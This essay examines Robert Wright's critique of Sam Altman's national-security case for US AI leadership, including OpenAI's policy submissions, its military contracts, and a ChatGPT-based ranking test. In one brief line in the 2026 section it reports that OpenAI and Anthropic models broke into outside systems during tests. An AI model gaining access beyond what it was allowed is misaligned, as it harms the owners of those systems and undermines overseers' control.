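# Robert Wright's criticism of Sam Altman's national-security case for American AI leadership

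## What Altman argued, and who Robert Wright is

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In *Who will control the future of AI?*, a Washington Post op-ed published on 25 July 2024, he argued that the United States and its democratic allies must keep their lead in artificial intelligence (AI) over authoritarian states. Robert Wright, an American journalist who publishes the NonZero Newsletter, objects that such arguments serve OpenAI's commercial interests and push the United States and China toward a dangerous race. In *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT*, Wright (2025) described warnings of a Chinese peril as "a smart lobbying tactic" for big AI companies, though he called this only a hypothesis.

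Wright calls this attitude China hawkism. A China hawk sees China as a grave threat and favours confronting or outcompeting it. Some China hawks are sincere and others are opportunists, and Wright suspects Altman of being an opportunist. His main essay on Altman, NonZero Newsletter's *Sam Altman Goes Full Emperor*, came out in early October 2024. The Washington Post also ran it, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024). In the essay, Wright responds to the case for giant data centres that OpenAI had taken to the White House in September, and he does not mention the July op-ed. The op-ed is still the better text for judging Altman's position, because Altman set out his reasoning and policies together in it.

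### The argument of the op-ed

Altman begins with a choice between two futures and writes, "There is no third option." In the first, which he calls democratic AI, the United States and allied nations develop AI, spread its benefits and open access to it. In the second, authoritarian AI, states or movements with different values use AI to entrench and extend their power.

Much depends on that sentence, and Altman gives no argument for it. Taken literally, it rules out a world in which neither bloc leads by much, and also one in which the rivals agree to binding limits on both.

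Altman then warns about Russia and China, in one line each. He cites Vladimir Putin's prediction that victory in AI would make a country "the ruler of the world", and China's stated aim of leading in AI by 2030. Both are evidence of ambition. On capability, Altman says only that the United States is ahead and might not stay there, since authoritarian governments will spend enormous sums to catch up. He does not estimate how large the lead is or how fast it is shrinking.

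Altman predicts that if such governments took the lead, they would keep AI's scientific, medical and educational benefits to themselves. They would also spy on their own citizens in new ways, build new cyberweapons, and force American and other companies to hand over user data. The last claim is the hardest to follow, because a government can already make such demands of companies that do business on its territory, and Altman does not explain how leading in AI would let it force other companies to comply.

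Altman's remedy is a US-led coalition of like-minded countries, though he does not list its members. He argues that the existing American lead would give other countries a reason to join, since many want access to the technology, and that freely available open-source models would add to the attraction. He says this is urgent because today's systems are only limited assistants and the advances that follow will open a decisive period. His argument is an example of national-security framing, which presents AI development mainly as a contest that the United States must win against rival states.

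### The four measures

Altman then names four things that American government and industry need to get right. He attaches no budget to any of them.

The first is security. AI companies should harden their data centres and networks against hackers who want to steal training data or model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run a model without paying to train it. Altman asks the government for a partnership to develop these defences as fast as possible, which would give OpenAI public help in guarding its most valuable property. This is the least controversial of the four. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, a hostile statement issued the same day by an advocacy group that wanted Congress to regulate AI, conceded the need for better cybersecurity. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* reported that the AI researcher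 Melanie Mitchell found it ironic that Altman worries about hackers stealing training data from OpenAI but says nothing of AI companies that take the data from the people who created it.

Infrastructure is second, and it is where OpenAI's interests are plainest. The company cannot train or sell its models without computing power, so a public contribution to the cost would help it directly. Altman wants policymakers to work with companies, through public-private partnerships, to build far more data centres and power plants, and to invest in training engineers and researchers. His precedent is the early laying of fibre-optic and coaxial cable, which he credits with putting the United States at the centre of the digital economy for decades. He also promises jobs across the country. He doesn't give the scale in the op-ed, but according to press reports that Wright relayed in the NonZero Newsletter,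 he recommended five to seven data centres in the September pitch to the White House. Each would draw about 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five nuclear reactors, for a total of 25 to 35 gigawatts. Mitchell's other complaint was that Altman had left out the effect of so much electricity use on the climate.

Altman's third point is what he calls commercial diplomacy. He asks Washington to make clear how it will apply export controls and foreign investment rules as other countries build AI systems, and to decide which chips, training data and code may be housed in data centres abroad. The most important existing controls were the chip controls, US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. President Biden introduced them in October 2022 to slow China's progress in AI, as Wright (2024) explained in *Has Biden's Chip-War Chief Met Her Match?* Their effect was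 already in dispute when the op-ed appeared. The next day, Wright (2024) reported in *Kamala's Very Good Foreign Policy Guy* that three Georgetown University scholars believed the controls were speeding up the growth of China's own chip industry.

GZERO Media took Altman to be urging additional export controls, but his wording is milder. He asks for "clarity" about how the government means to implement them. That would help OpenAI, which hopes to build and sell in many countries, learn which markets are open, and a growing coalition would bring it customers. OpenAI would also accept some limits, since Altman grants that some of the most sensitive material may have to stay in the United States.

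The fourth measure concerns global norms for developing and deploying AI, emphasizing safety and a role for poorer countries. Altman offers several models and does not choose among them. One is a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Another would link the AI safety institutes that countries such as Japan and Britain were setting up, and add an investment fund that countries could draw on to expand their computing capacity if they accept "democratic AI protocols". The last is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's system of addresses. A body with inspectors could constrain OpenAI, while one modelled on ICANN might do little more than set common standards.

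Altman leaves the choice open, so it is hard to say what the fourth measure would require of anybody. Governments would have to negotiate, and perhaps pay into the fund. OpenAI would face no new obligation in the near term, and the fund might well enlarge its market. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, called the safety part of the agenda "vaporware" and complained that Altman was not asking for any immediate regulation. The complaint is accurate, since the word "regulation" does not occur in the op-ed. GZERO Media read the op-ed as hinting that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Altman never writes this, though he does attribute the American lead to a political system that has "empowered" companies, entrepreneurs and academics to innovate.

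Under this fourth heading, Altman writes that setting norms will "require us to engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue". It is therefore wrong to describe the op-ed as a call for pure confrontation. Readers of the news coverage could easily make this mistake, because Axios and Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, both left the sentence out when they summarised the four measures.

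Altman gives one sentence to talking with China, and it concerns norms. He does not propose to discuss the pace of development or who should lead, and a fund reserved for countries that accept democratic protocols would presumably exclude China as he describes it. Wright had asked for much more a year earlier in *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (Wright, 2023), which urged Washington to reverse its slide toward a second cold war and draw China into an international effort to guide the technology. Both men favour engagement, but Altman wants it alongside a contest that the democracies must win, whereas Wright wants it to replace that contest.

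### The pitch to government

Altman previewed the op-ed in a telephone interview with Axios on 24 July, where he emphasised winning and building. He said he was grateful for what the White House and Congress had begun, but did not see "the level of seriousness that this warrants". He said the democratic world, with a small "d", needed "to win here". He wanted state governments to do more about data centres, power, water and manufacturing, and admitted that this would be difficult and slow. With a presidential election less than four months away, he said OpenAI would work with whoever won and that the next president would face very substantial decisions about AI.

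Scott Bade, an analyst at the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion", meaning an industry that a government supports because it considers the industry important to national strength. In Bade's view, every emerging technology sector presents itself as essential to American power and asks for subsidies on that ground. His remark fits the infrastructure measure well but hardly fits the fourth measure. It also applies to industries whose claims to strategic importance are sound, so Altman could still be right about China even if Bade's description is accurate.

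### Robert Wright and non-zero-sum games

Wright's interest in non-zero-sum games, in which both sides can gain or both can lose, long predates this dispute. His book *Nonzero: The Logic of Human Destiny*, published in 2000, argues that biological and cultural evolution have a direction, and that the logic of such games drives it. He has also written *The Moral Animal*, on evolutionary psychology, and *Why Buddhism Is True*. In 2005 he co-founded Bloggingheads.tv, an early site for video interviews, and he now hosts the podcast *Robert Wright's Nonzero* alongside the NonZero Newsletter. The newsletter's statement of purpose, *Politics, human nature, and tips on averting the apocalypse*, lists AI arms races, climate change and pandemics among the games that nations are now playing.

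Suppose, for example, two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to race ahead with a risky technology or show restraint. The payoffs are invented, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is not zero-sum, because the two payoffs add up to 6 when both sides hold back and only 2 when both race. In a zero-sum game the total would be the same in every cell, and one side could gain only if the other lost. But each side scores more by racing, whatever the other does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. If they sign an agreement, with inspections, that takes 2 points from a side that cheats, racing against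 a rival that holds back yields 2 instead of 4. Each side then does better by keeping the agreement, as long as the other does.

Neither Altman nor Wright puts figures on these outcomes, but they would clearly fill in the table differently. Altman most fears that the democracies will hold back while an authoritarian rival races. For him the 0 in that cell should perhaps be −10, which makes restraint reckless unless the inspections are very good. When he says there is "no third option", he in effect removes the cell in which both sides restrain themselves. Wright worries most about the cell in which both race. If that outcome is −5 for each side and falling behind stays at 0, racing is no longer the best reply even to a rival who races. Much of their disagreement is about which of those two outcomes is worse and whether mutual restraint is possible at all.

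Wright has since carried the argument into a book, *The God Test: Artificial Intelligence and Our Coming Cosmic Reckoning*, which appeared in June 2026. He argues that AI confronts humanity with a test, which people can pass only by overcoming the tribal psychology that sets groups against each other. The skill he values most is cognitive empathy, which means working out what is going on in another person's mind rather than sharing their feelings. Kaiser Kuo interviewed him about the book on the Sinica Podcast and titled the episode *But China!*, after the two-word talking point that Wright thinks is most likely to lead Americans astray. Wright also criticizes Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI*, quotes Wright as calling Amodei's thinking about the AI race a "suicidal ideology", even though he considers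 Amodei more sincere than most.

Wright has come to favour stronger government action on AI. In his October 2024 essay on Altman, he declined to support a pause in training the largest AI models because he considered it infeasible. He wanted governments at least to avoid speeding AI up with subsidies, and he proposed a special tax on the power AI data centres use, to slow progress a little. By November 2026 he was arguing for a national pause in the NonZero Newsletter, under the title *It's Time to Start Governing AI*.

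## How Wright explains the change in Altman and OpenAI

Wright distrusts Altman largely because of what Altman used to say. In his October 2024 essay in the NonZero Newsletter, Wright argues that Altman once sounded like the opposite of an accelerationist but has since become one. Accelerationists hold that faster technological progress is better, especially in AI.

In early 2015, ten months before co-founding OpenAI with Elon Musk and others, Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2022 he told the journalist Steven Johnson that OpenAI had been able to release its language model GPT-3 slowly and carefully because it had capped its investors' returns. He added, "Gradual change in the world is better than sudden change." In May 2023 he proposed to the Senate that companies building powerful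 AI should need a federal licence. Wright (2023) reported that week, in *Will AI turn Trumpists into globalists?*, that Senator Richard Blumenthal found him "night and day compared to other CEOs".

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking investors to expand the world's capacity to make chips and generate power. One unnamed source put the cost at 5 to 7 trillion dollars, which Wright (2024), in *Sam Altman's Big, Bad Idea*, estimated to be more than 5 percent of the world's economic output. The pitch to the White House followed in September. That same month, it emerged that OpenAI planned to become a fully for-profit company. This would remove the cap on its profits, which Altman had credited with letting OpenAI go slowly.

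Altman never stopped saying that he worried about speed, however. In October 2023 he said that society needed to "confront" how fast AI would change people's work. In May 2024, at a Brookings Institution event, he said that the speed and size of the economic disruption worried him most. But Wright (2024) noted with some exasperation in *Sam Altman's Very Good, Very Bad Week* that Altman complained in the same conversation that a shortage of energy might keep the world from running as many AI chips as it should. The biggest change between 2023 and 2024 was in what he asked of government, which went from licences to power plants.

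Altman has an answer to the charge of inconsistency. In October 2023 he said that OpenAI puts its tools into the hands of billions of people partly so that they can think about what is coming and discuss it. Gradual change would then mean releasing many modest systems early instead of one very powerful system late, and Altman could have meant the same thing in 2022. Wright was unconvinced, because Silicon Valley had offered similar assurances about social media. The answer also covers only how products are released, and trillions of dollars' worth of new chips would bring more powerful systems sooner, however carefully OpenAI released each one.

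Wright also criticizes OpenAI for opposing a California AI safety bill even after the bill was weakened and Anthropic dropped its initial opposition. The governor vetoed the bill that autumn. OpenAI's opposition is weaker evidence of a reversal, because Altman had asked the Senate for federal rules, and OpenAI's stated objection was that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate the most advanced models.

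Better evidence about the company comes from Jan Leike, who had co-led its team studying how to keep very capable AI under control. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint concerned how the company divided its effort, which he had seen from inside and outsiders could not easily see.

### Different reasons for different audiences

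Wright says Altman's reason for now thinking the world had to move so fast "depends on who he's talking to," and gives two examples from a single week in September 2024. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had presented its data-centre plan to the Biden administration as necessary to compete with China. Altman also published an essay, "The Intelligence Age", which Miscellany Central's *It's Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word* (2024) described as a manifesto promising boundless prosperity. In the essay, Altman warned that without enough infrastructure, AI would become a scarce resource "that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich. Wright compares Altman to a cold warrior in his dealings with the White House and to Gandhi in the essay.

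Of Wright's observations, this one bears most directly on the op-ed, since it suggests that Altman invoked China when doing so would persuade his audience. Wright's evidence is thin. He knew of the White House pitch only through Bloomberg's description. The two reasons can both be true, and most people who want something stress whichever reason will appeal to the listener. Altman had also raised the Chinese threat publicly two months earlier, in a national newspaper op-ed that also promised to spread AI's benefits.

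Still, the two reasons support different policies on who gets the chips. If scarcity leads to war, the remedy is to make computing power plentiful everywhere, including in China, but staying ahead of China requires the United States to keep some of that power from it. Altman favors building more computing power in both his essay and his op-ed, but the two pieces differ on sharing it, a difference Wright does not pursue.

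Wright also passes over a detail in his own account. According to the Wall Street Journal, the investors Altman was courting in February 2024 included the government of the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. Five months later, Altman wrote in the Washington Post that the world had to choose between democratic and authoritarian AI. He could reasonably reply that the Emirates are friendly to the United States and that he meant hostile autocracies, but that reply divides countries by alliance, whereas in the op-ed he divides them by form of government.

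The op-ed's language certainly suited its moment. *Guardians of the Blob-Based Order* (Wright, 2024), published that May, calls the global struggle against autocracy President Biden's "go-to foreign policy theme". Wright was attacking Biden and did not connect the theme with Altman, who took it up in July. Altman could have done so out of opportunism, or because he sincerely believed it and wanted Biden's officials to listen.

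### Two guesses about motive

Wright has offered two explanations for why someone who feared superhuman AI would hurry to build it. He presents both as guesses, and they differ on whether the fear was real.

Wright published the earlier explanation, *Sam Altman, aspiring savior* (Wright, 2023), in December, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman and he had won his job back. It treats both Altman's fear of AI and his hurry to build it as sincere. Wright relies on another line from the 2015 blog post, in which Altman wrote that regulation should ideally hold back "the bad guys" and "speed up the good guys". Altman added that what happened with the first superhuman system would be very important. If somebody is going to build such a system, the first one will shape everything afterwards, and a careful builder can keep it aligned with human interests, then a good person who is frightened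 of the technology has a reason to build it first.

The quotations are on the record, as is a 2019 post in which Altman advised ambitious people to "Have almost too much self-belief". Wright's explanation also assumes that Altman counts himself among the good guys, which Wright presents as a guess ("I'm guessing"). He allows that Altman probably is one, as humans go. But he objects that a sprint does harm along the way, through lost jobs and new weapons for criminals, whoever wins it. Someone with too much self-belief may also never ask how much harm the sprint will have done if he turns out not to be the savior. Wright would like the heads of AI companies to use John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people design a society without knowing which place in it they will occupy. The chief executive of OpenAI would then have to choose the pace of AI knowing that he might turn out to be a support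 worker whose job a chatbot had taken.

If this explanation is right, Altman changed less than Wright's later essay implies. The op-ed applies the 2015 reasoning to countries: somebody will lead, and the leader will shape what follows, so the good side, now the democracies, must hurry.

In October 2024 Wright said he was "toying with another theory". Altman's 2015 warnings seemed to echo Musk's own fears at the time, and Musk later helped fund OpenAI. Wright asks whether Altman already wanted Musk's money and emphasized what they had in common, then adds, "Who knows?" The dates are consistent with this, and Musk did co-chair OpenAI with Altman, but Wright has no letter, witness or draft to show what Altman intended.

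Within days, the Center for AI Policy restated Wright's guess as fact, without offering further evidence. It praised the version of the essay that the Washington Post ran as "Sam Altman's Imperial Reach" and wrote that once Altman had Musk's money he "could stop pretending to care about safety".

There are good reasons to doubt the Musk theory. In 2023 Wright himself took the 2015 post as a sign of sincerity, because Altman wrote it before he was prominent enough to have a reason to fake concern. Wright's later essay offers a possible reason without mentioning that he had once ruled it out. Altman also kept voicing the fear for years after Musk left. In January 2023 he told a conference that the worst case was "lights out for all of us", a remark Wright quoted that June. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?*, Altman said in a later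 talk in Washington that his biggest worry was that "the models accidentally take over the world".

Altman may always have had new people to impress, such as senators or researchers who cared about safety. But if the theory relies on that, nothing he says about risk could count against it.

The theory persists because Altman has a reputation for deceiving people. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, said in May 2024 that he had withheld information from the board for years and in some cases lied to it outright. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Toner was a party to the dispute, but her charges are specific, and she said the other directors who voted with her had also stopped believing him. If she is right, Altman was capable of misleading a donor, but that does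 not show that he misled this one.

For Wright, both theories are about power more than money. Critics circulated a video of Altman telling the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI when reports said he might receive about $10 billion worth. Wright thought they were "hating on the wrong part of Altman". He preferred a remark by Paul Graham, Altman's mentor at the investment firm Y Combinator, that "Sam is extremely good at getting powerful". Money may deserve more attention than Wright gives it. According to Miscellany Central, OpenAI was spending some $7 billion a year, far more than it took in. It had also just raised $6.6 billion. A company in that position has to promise rapid growth, whatever its chief executive wants for himself.

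### OpenAI and the armed forces

Wright does not mention OpenAI's military work in his October essay, though it is the clearest documented change in the company. OpenAI's usage rules barred "military and warfare" applications until January 2024, when the company removed that wording. OpenAI said it still forbade people to use its tools to develop weapons or harm others, but wanted to permit national-security work that fitted its mission, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Protesters gathered against the change in February, and Wright noted the protest in one line.

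In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board. Nakasone is a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, until that February. OpenAI said it wanted his knowledge of cybersecurity and gave him a seat on its safety and security committee. The appointment is at least consistent with the op-ed published six weeks later, which listed protecting AI companies from hackers first among its four measures.

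Evidence of the sales effort appeared two weeks after Wright's essay, in Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024). In December OpenAI agreed to help Anduril, a maker of military technology, improve the systems that American forces use against drones. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Forges Tie-Up To Defense Industry* (2024) called this OpenAI's first partnership with a commercial weapons maker. Some employees raised ethical concerns. Altman replied in a statement that OpenAI was proud "to help keep safe the people who risk their lives" for the country, according to GZERO Media's *The AI military-industrial complex is here*. In Burke's less flattering account, *How OpenAI Hacked The Military-Industrial Complex* (2026), the company hired Washington insiders and used their connections to win Pentagon contracts.

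By the time Altman published the op-ed, OpenAI had opened its products to defence customers and put a former intelligence chief on its board. The company stood to gain if the US government came to see AI as a matter of national security. But if Altman sincerely believed what he wrote, he would also have wanted the American armed forces to have good AI, so these facts don't establish his motive.

The other companies are a harder problem for Wright's explanation. In November 2024 Meta dropped its own ban on military use, and three days later Anthropic partnered with the defence contractor Palantir to supply American intelligence agencies. Google loosened its rules too. Axios attributed the pattern to an industry that has always been eager to sell when the government spends on defence technology. Neither a savior complex in Altman nor a plan to charm Musk can explain Mark Zuckerberg's decision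 at Meta. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT's Head Honcho* (2026) goes further and argues that the AI sector will demand scale and speed whoever is in charge. Wright seems partly aware of this, since he discussed the militarization of AI as a general trend on The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* in November 2024.

But individual leaders have sometimes mattered. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to give the American military unrestricted use of its models, citing mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Let's Be Evil* (Hanna, Muldowney and Bender, 2026) recounts that OpenAI then made its own deal with the military. Altman told his staff that he would draw "red lines" against the same two uses. Legal experts cited in Briefly's *OpenAI is opening the door to government spying*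 thought the published parts of the contract would probably not prevent either. The two companies faced similar commercial pressure but chose differently, and OpenAI made the choice a reader would expect from Wright's portrait of Altman.

### Altman in 2026

Wright returned to Altman in April 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. A few days before the attack, the New Yorker had published a long profile by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, full of anonymous testimony that Altman deceives people. A former director described "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of Altman's deceptions. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) uses the profile in an argument about regulation. Anthropic had just held back a model called Mythos because it was so good at breaking into software, and an investor had praised this as proof that AI companies need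 little supervision. Wright answered that the next such decision might fall to a reckless chief executive "of less than sterling character", and that the profile made one easy to imagine. He added that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $50 million to a political fund that fights AI regulation.

The argument is stronger than the theories of 2023 and 2024 because it does not depend on knowing what Altman wants. Wright was not fully confident that Altman or Anthropic's Dario Amodei would show enough restraint, and that doubt is a reason for outside rules even if both men mean well. He speculated that people were now willing to criticize Altman to reporters because OpenAI had lost ground to Anthropic, but conceded that this "could well be wrong".

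Altman's actions that summer look out of character for the man in Wright's essays. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development if it began to escape human control. Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, he had also talked with the White House about building such tools, and he wanted the government, rather than any one company, to control them and decide when to use them.

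Altman volunteered to give the government a brake on his company, which someone who cared only about his own power would be unlikely to do. The offer partly answers Wright's 2023 complaint that Altman was not pushing hard for shared norms of restraint. It also counts against calling Altman an accelerationist without qualification, since an accelerationist would not want the brake to exist.

The offer required little of OpenAI at the time, however. Altman wanted the government to have the option of slowing AI later, and Axios did not report him asking for an immediate slowdown. In those meetings he mainly discussed the power of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra models, an early version of which had just produced advances on ten open problems in mathematics. Officials who had wanted to hear about growth in 2024 also now had reason to want to hear about control. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed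 that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, and a Chinese company had released a model that anyone could download and that matched the best American ones.

Wright's savior theory explains all this better than his Musk theory does. A man who fears superhuman AI and trusts himself to build it would want a government brake on AI development that also stopped his rivals, and would keep building until the government used it. But a sincere executive who thinks no company can safely slow down alone would act the same way. Telling the two apart would require seeing how Altman responded if the government proposed using the brake while OpenAI was ahead.

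## Wright's claim that warnings about China are a lobbying tactic

Wright's hypothesis is that "some of the China hawkism" in Silicon Valley is a lobbying tactic. If an AI company presents China as a grave threat, officials may come to see winning the AI race as a national need, and so subsidize American companies and hold off on regulations that might slow them down. Wright admitted that he could not see into Altman's mind.

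Companies do use warnings about China this way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) describes Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony after a scandal over Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

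The firm's co-founder, Marc Andreessen, has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI start talking about beating the Chinese once he brings China up, according to Responsible Statecraft. He was describing his own success, so he may have exaggerated it. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, told Wright in 2024 that he had heard much the same about Washington in general, though he acknowledged that this was hearsay.

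It is harder to show that the companies' warnings changed what the government did. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, in January 2025, and declared American dominance in AI to be national policy that same week, before the companies sent him their advice in March. His AI Action Plan in July called for faster permits for data centres, less state regulation and more government purchases of AI. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* noted that many of the recommendations matched its own. But Trump may have wanted all this anyway, in which case the companies were repeating his own views. In December 2025, as NonZero Newsletter's *The China Chip Rorschach Test* recounts, he agreed to sell advanced chips to China in the same week that he authorized punishing states that regulate AI, so fear of China can hardly have been his only reason for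 sparing AI companies from state laws.

### The ChatGPT test

In May 2025 Wright ran what he called a preliminary test of his hypothesis. He reasoned that if lobbying drove much of the alarm about China, the companies that played up the threat most should also lobby hardest. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all answered the administration's request for advice on the Action Plan. Wright's team gave the three submissions to ChatGPT and asked it to rank the companies by how much they emphasized the need to beat China, and then by how much they appealed for government support, whether through subsidies or loose regulation.

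OpenAI came first on both lists. ChatGPT cited the company's repeated references to the Chinese Communist Party and to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It also listed OpenAI's requests for relief from state laws, liability protection and public help with infrastructure. Wright awarded Altman mock gold medals for "Chinaphobia fomentation" and "Regulatory parasitism".

The second places did not match. Wright granted that this might seem to contradict his hypothesis, but called it "remarkably nuanced confirmation". He had often said that the China hawkism of Anthropic's Dario Amodei seemed more ideological and less opportunistic than Altman's. If Amodei means what he says, Anthropic's warnings about China need not increase or decrease with its requests for help.

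Wright was partly joking, but he also relaxed his standard halfway through the article. He first proposed to check whether the companies came in the same order on both lists, and they did not. When he announced the result, he predicted only that the same company would come first on both. A randomly ordered second list would put OpenAI first one time in three. Spearman's coefficient, a common measure of agreement between two rankings, is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Here two companies each moved by one place, so the coefficient is 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5. Three companies in random order would score 0.5 or higher half the time.

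Wright also relied on one model and reported one reading. He had been criticizing Altman for months, so he already expected a particular company to rank first. The two rankings were not independent either, because OpenAI attached a warning about China to many of its requests, and a model looking for either would often find both. Wright could have used a larger sample, since Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, had already compared Microsoft's proposals with those of the other three, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a submission from Amazon.

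### What the companies asked for

The submissions support ChatGPT's assessment of OpenAI. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed the company's submission, which tied all five of its groups of proposals to China.

One proposal concerned state laws. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills by early March, and Lehane proposed that companies joining a federal partnership get liability protections, including federal pre-emption, under which federal law would override state rules on the security of the most advanced models. He argued that states can enforce such rules more easily on American companies than on Chinese ones, so China benefits when the rules slow American companies down. The argument is coherent, but it would count against almost any American regulation. Lehane named a California bill as an example of what Washington should override. OpenAI had opposed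 that bill in favour of federal rules, yet the federal partnership he now offered was "purely voluntary".

The link to China was most convenient for OpenAI on copyright. Lehane argued that Chinese developers will train on copyrighted work regardless of the law, and that if American companies cannot do so, "the race for AI is effectively over". Publishers were then suing OpenAI over this use of their work. Lehane did not estimate how much the extra data would matter or discuss paying for it.

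He wanted the government to support infrastructure with tax credits, loans and guaranteed purchases of computing power. He warned that hundreds of billions of dollars in global investment would otherwise flow to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party, but he cited no evidence for this. He also wanted federal agencies to approve AI tools faster, arguing that China had ambitious plans for AI in its own government. Federal approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector, so faster approval would have opened a large market to OpenAI sooner.

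Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission and complained that OpenAI invoked it in every proposal. OpenAI did invoke China in all five groups of proposals, but not for every measure in them. For example, Lehane did not mention China when he asked the government to digitize its paper records.

Google wanted much the same relief but hardly mentioned China. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google asked for pre-emption of state laws on advanced models, freedom to train on copyrighted work and looser export rules. It also argued that developers should not be held responsible for how customers use their models. It named China only in a passage about patents. Elsewhere it wrote of a "global AI competition", a phrase it repeated in its public summary. Google evidently thought it could ask for deregulation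 without dwelling on a Chinese threat, which fits poorly with the hypothesis that such requests and warnings about China go together.

Anthropic (2025) did nearly the opposite. It wanted America to remain "dominant over China and our other adversaries", but asked for neither pre-emption nor liability protection. It wrote that the government should require developers like itself to test for critical national-security risks if evidence showed that AI posed them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that talk of national security gives companies a nearly irresistible case against regulation, and quotes Anthropic's remark that China was advancing its efforts to build "powerful dual-use AI systems". But Anthropic made that remark to argue that the government should examine AI models, including American ones, more closely.

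| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State AI laws** | Override them for companies in a voluntary partnership | Override them for advanced models | No request |
| **Liability** | Protect companies in the partnership | Spare developers when customers misuse a model | No request |
| **Training on copyrighted work** | Protect it, or China wins | Protect it, to help science and innovation | No request |
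| **Power and data centres** | Tax credits, loans, guaranteed purchases | Faster permits, less risk for investors | 50 more gigawatts by 2027, faster permits |
| **Chip exports** | Stay strict on China, open up to most other countries | Ease the burden on American cloud companies | Tighten |
| **Government testing of models** | Voluntary | Voluntary | Required if evidence shows critical risks |

Anthropic thus stressed China more than Google did and asked for less relief from regulation. However, Wright's second list combined regulation with subsidies, and a company that asks for less of one may ask for more of the other. Anthropic proposed a larger and more specific electricity target for the government than Google did.

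### Altman and Amodei

Wright had contrasted the two men well before the test. On The Cognitive Revolution in November 2024, he said that nobody who had read Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" should have been surprised when Anthropic began working with the American military. Amodei had set out his foreign-policy ideology there, including a plan for a coalition of democracies. Most of the essay was about the good AI could do, and he had no obvious need to include a foreign policy.

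Anthropic's proposals also suited its business, though. It does not sell chips, so export controls on them cost it little and hold back its Chinese competitors. Axios reported that in July 2026 Amodei called for tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training one model on another's output), because both were helping China build powerful models that anyone can download. Those models compete with Anthropic's. By the standard Wright applies to Altman, Amodei could also look like an opportunist. But that month Amodei also called for mandatory safety testing, which someone who talked about China only to escape regulation would not do.

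The most informative disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic was about a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced American chips. Both companies worried that countries in the middle tier would let chips leak to China. Anthropic wanted stricter limits. Buyers in those countries could order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth some $40 million, without review, and Anthropic asked the government to consider lowering that number. OpenAI's Lehane wanted to move more countries into the top tier and abolish national caps on computing power. He used a sales term, "Total Addressable Market", to describe the world outside China and its few allies.

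So when guarding against China conflicted with selling abroad, OpenAI leaned toward selling. This is better evidence for Wright's claim than the ChatGPT ranking, but it isn't decisive. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that winning the race means getting the world to run on American technology, and a sincere China hawk could agree with him. Nvidia, which makes the chips, also said that America wins by sharing its technology, and like OpenAI it favored a way of beating China that suited the products it sold.

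### Sincere concern about China

A sincere China hawk running an AI company would also ask for government help, because he would think the country needed his company to succeed. A correlation between warnings and requests is therefore weak evidence about motive. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 percent of opportunists and 80 percent of sincere hawks would warn about China and ask for help. Someone who initially thought the two motives equally likely should, after seeing a company do both, raise the probability of opportunism to only about 53 percent.

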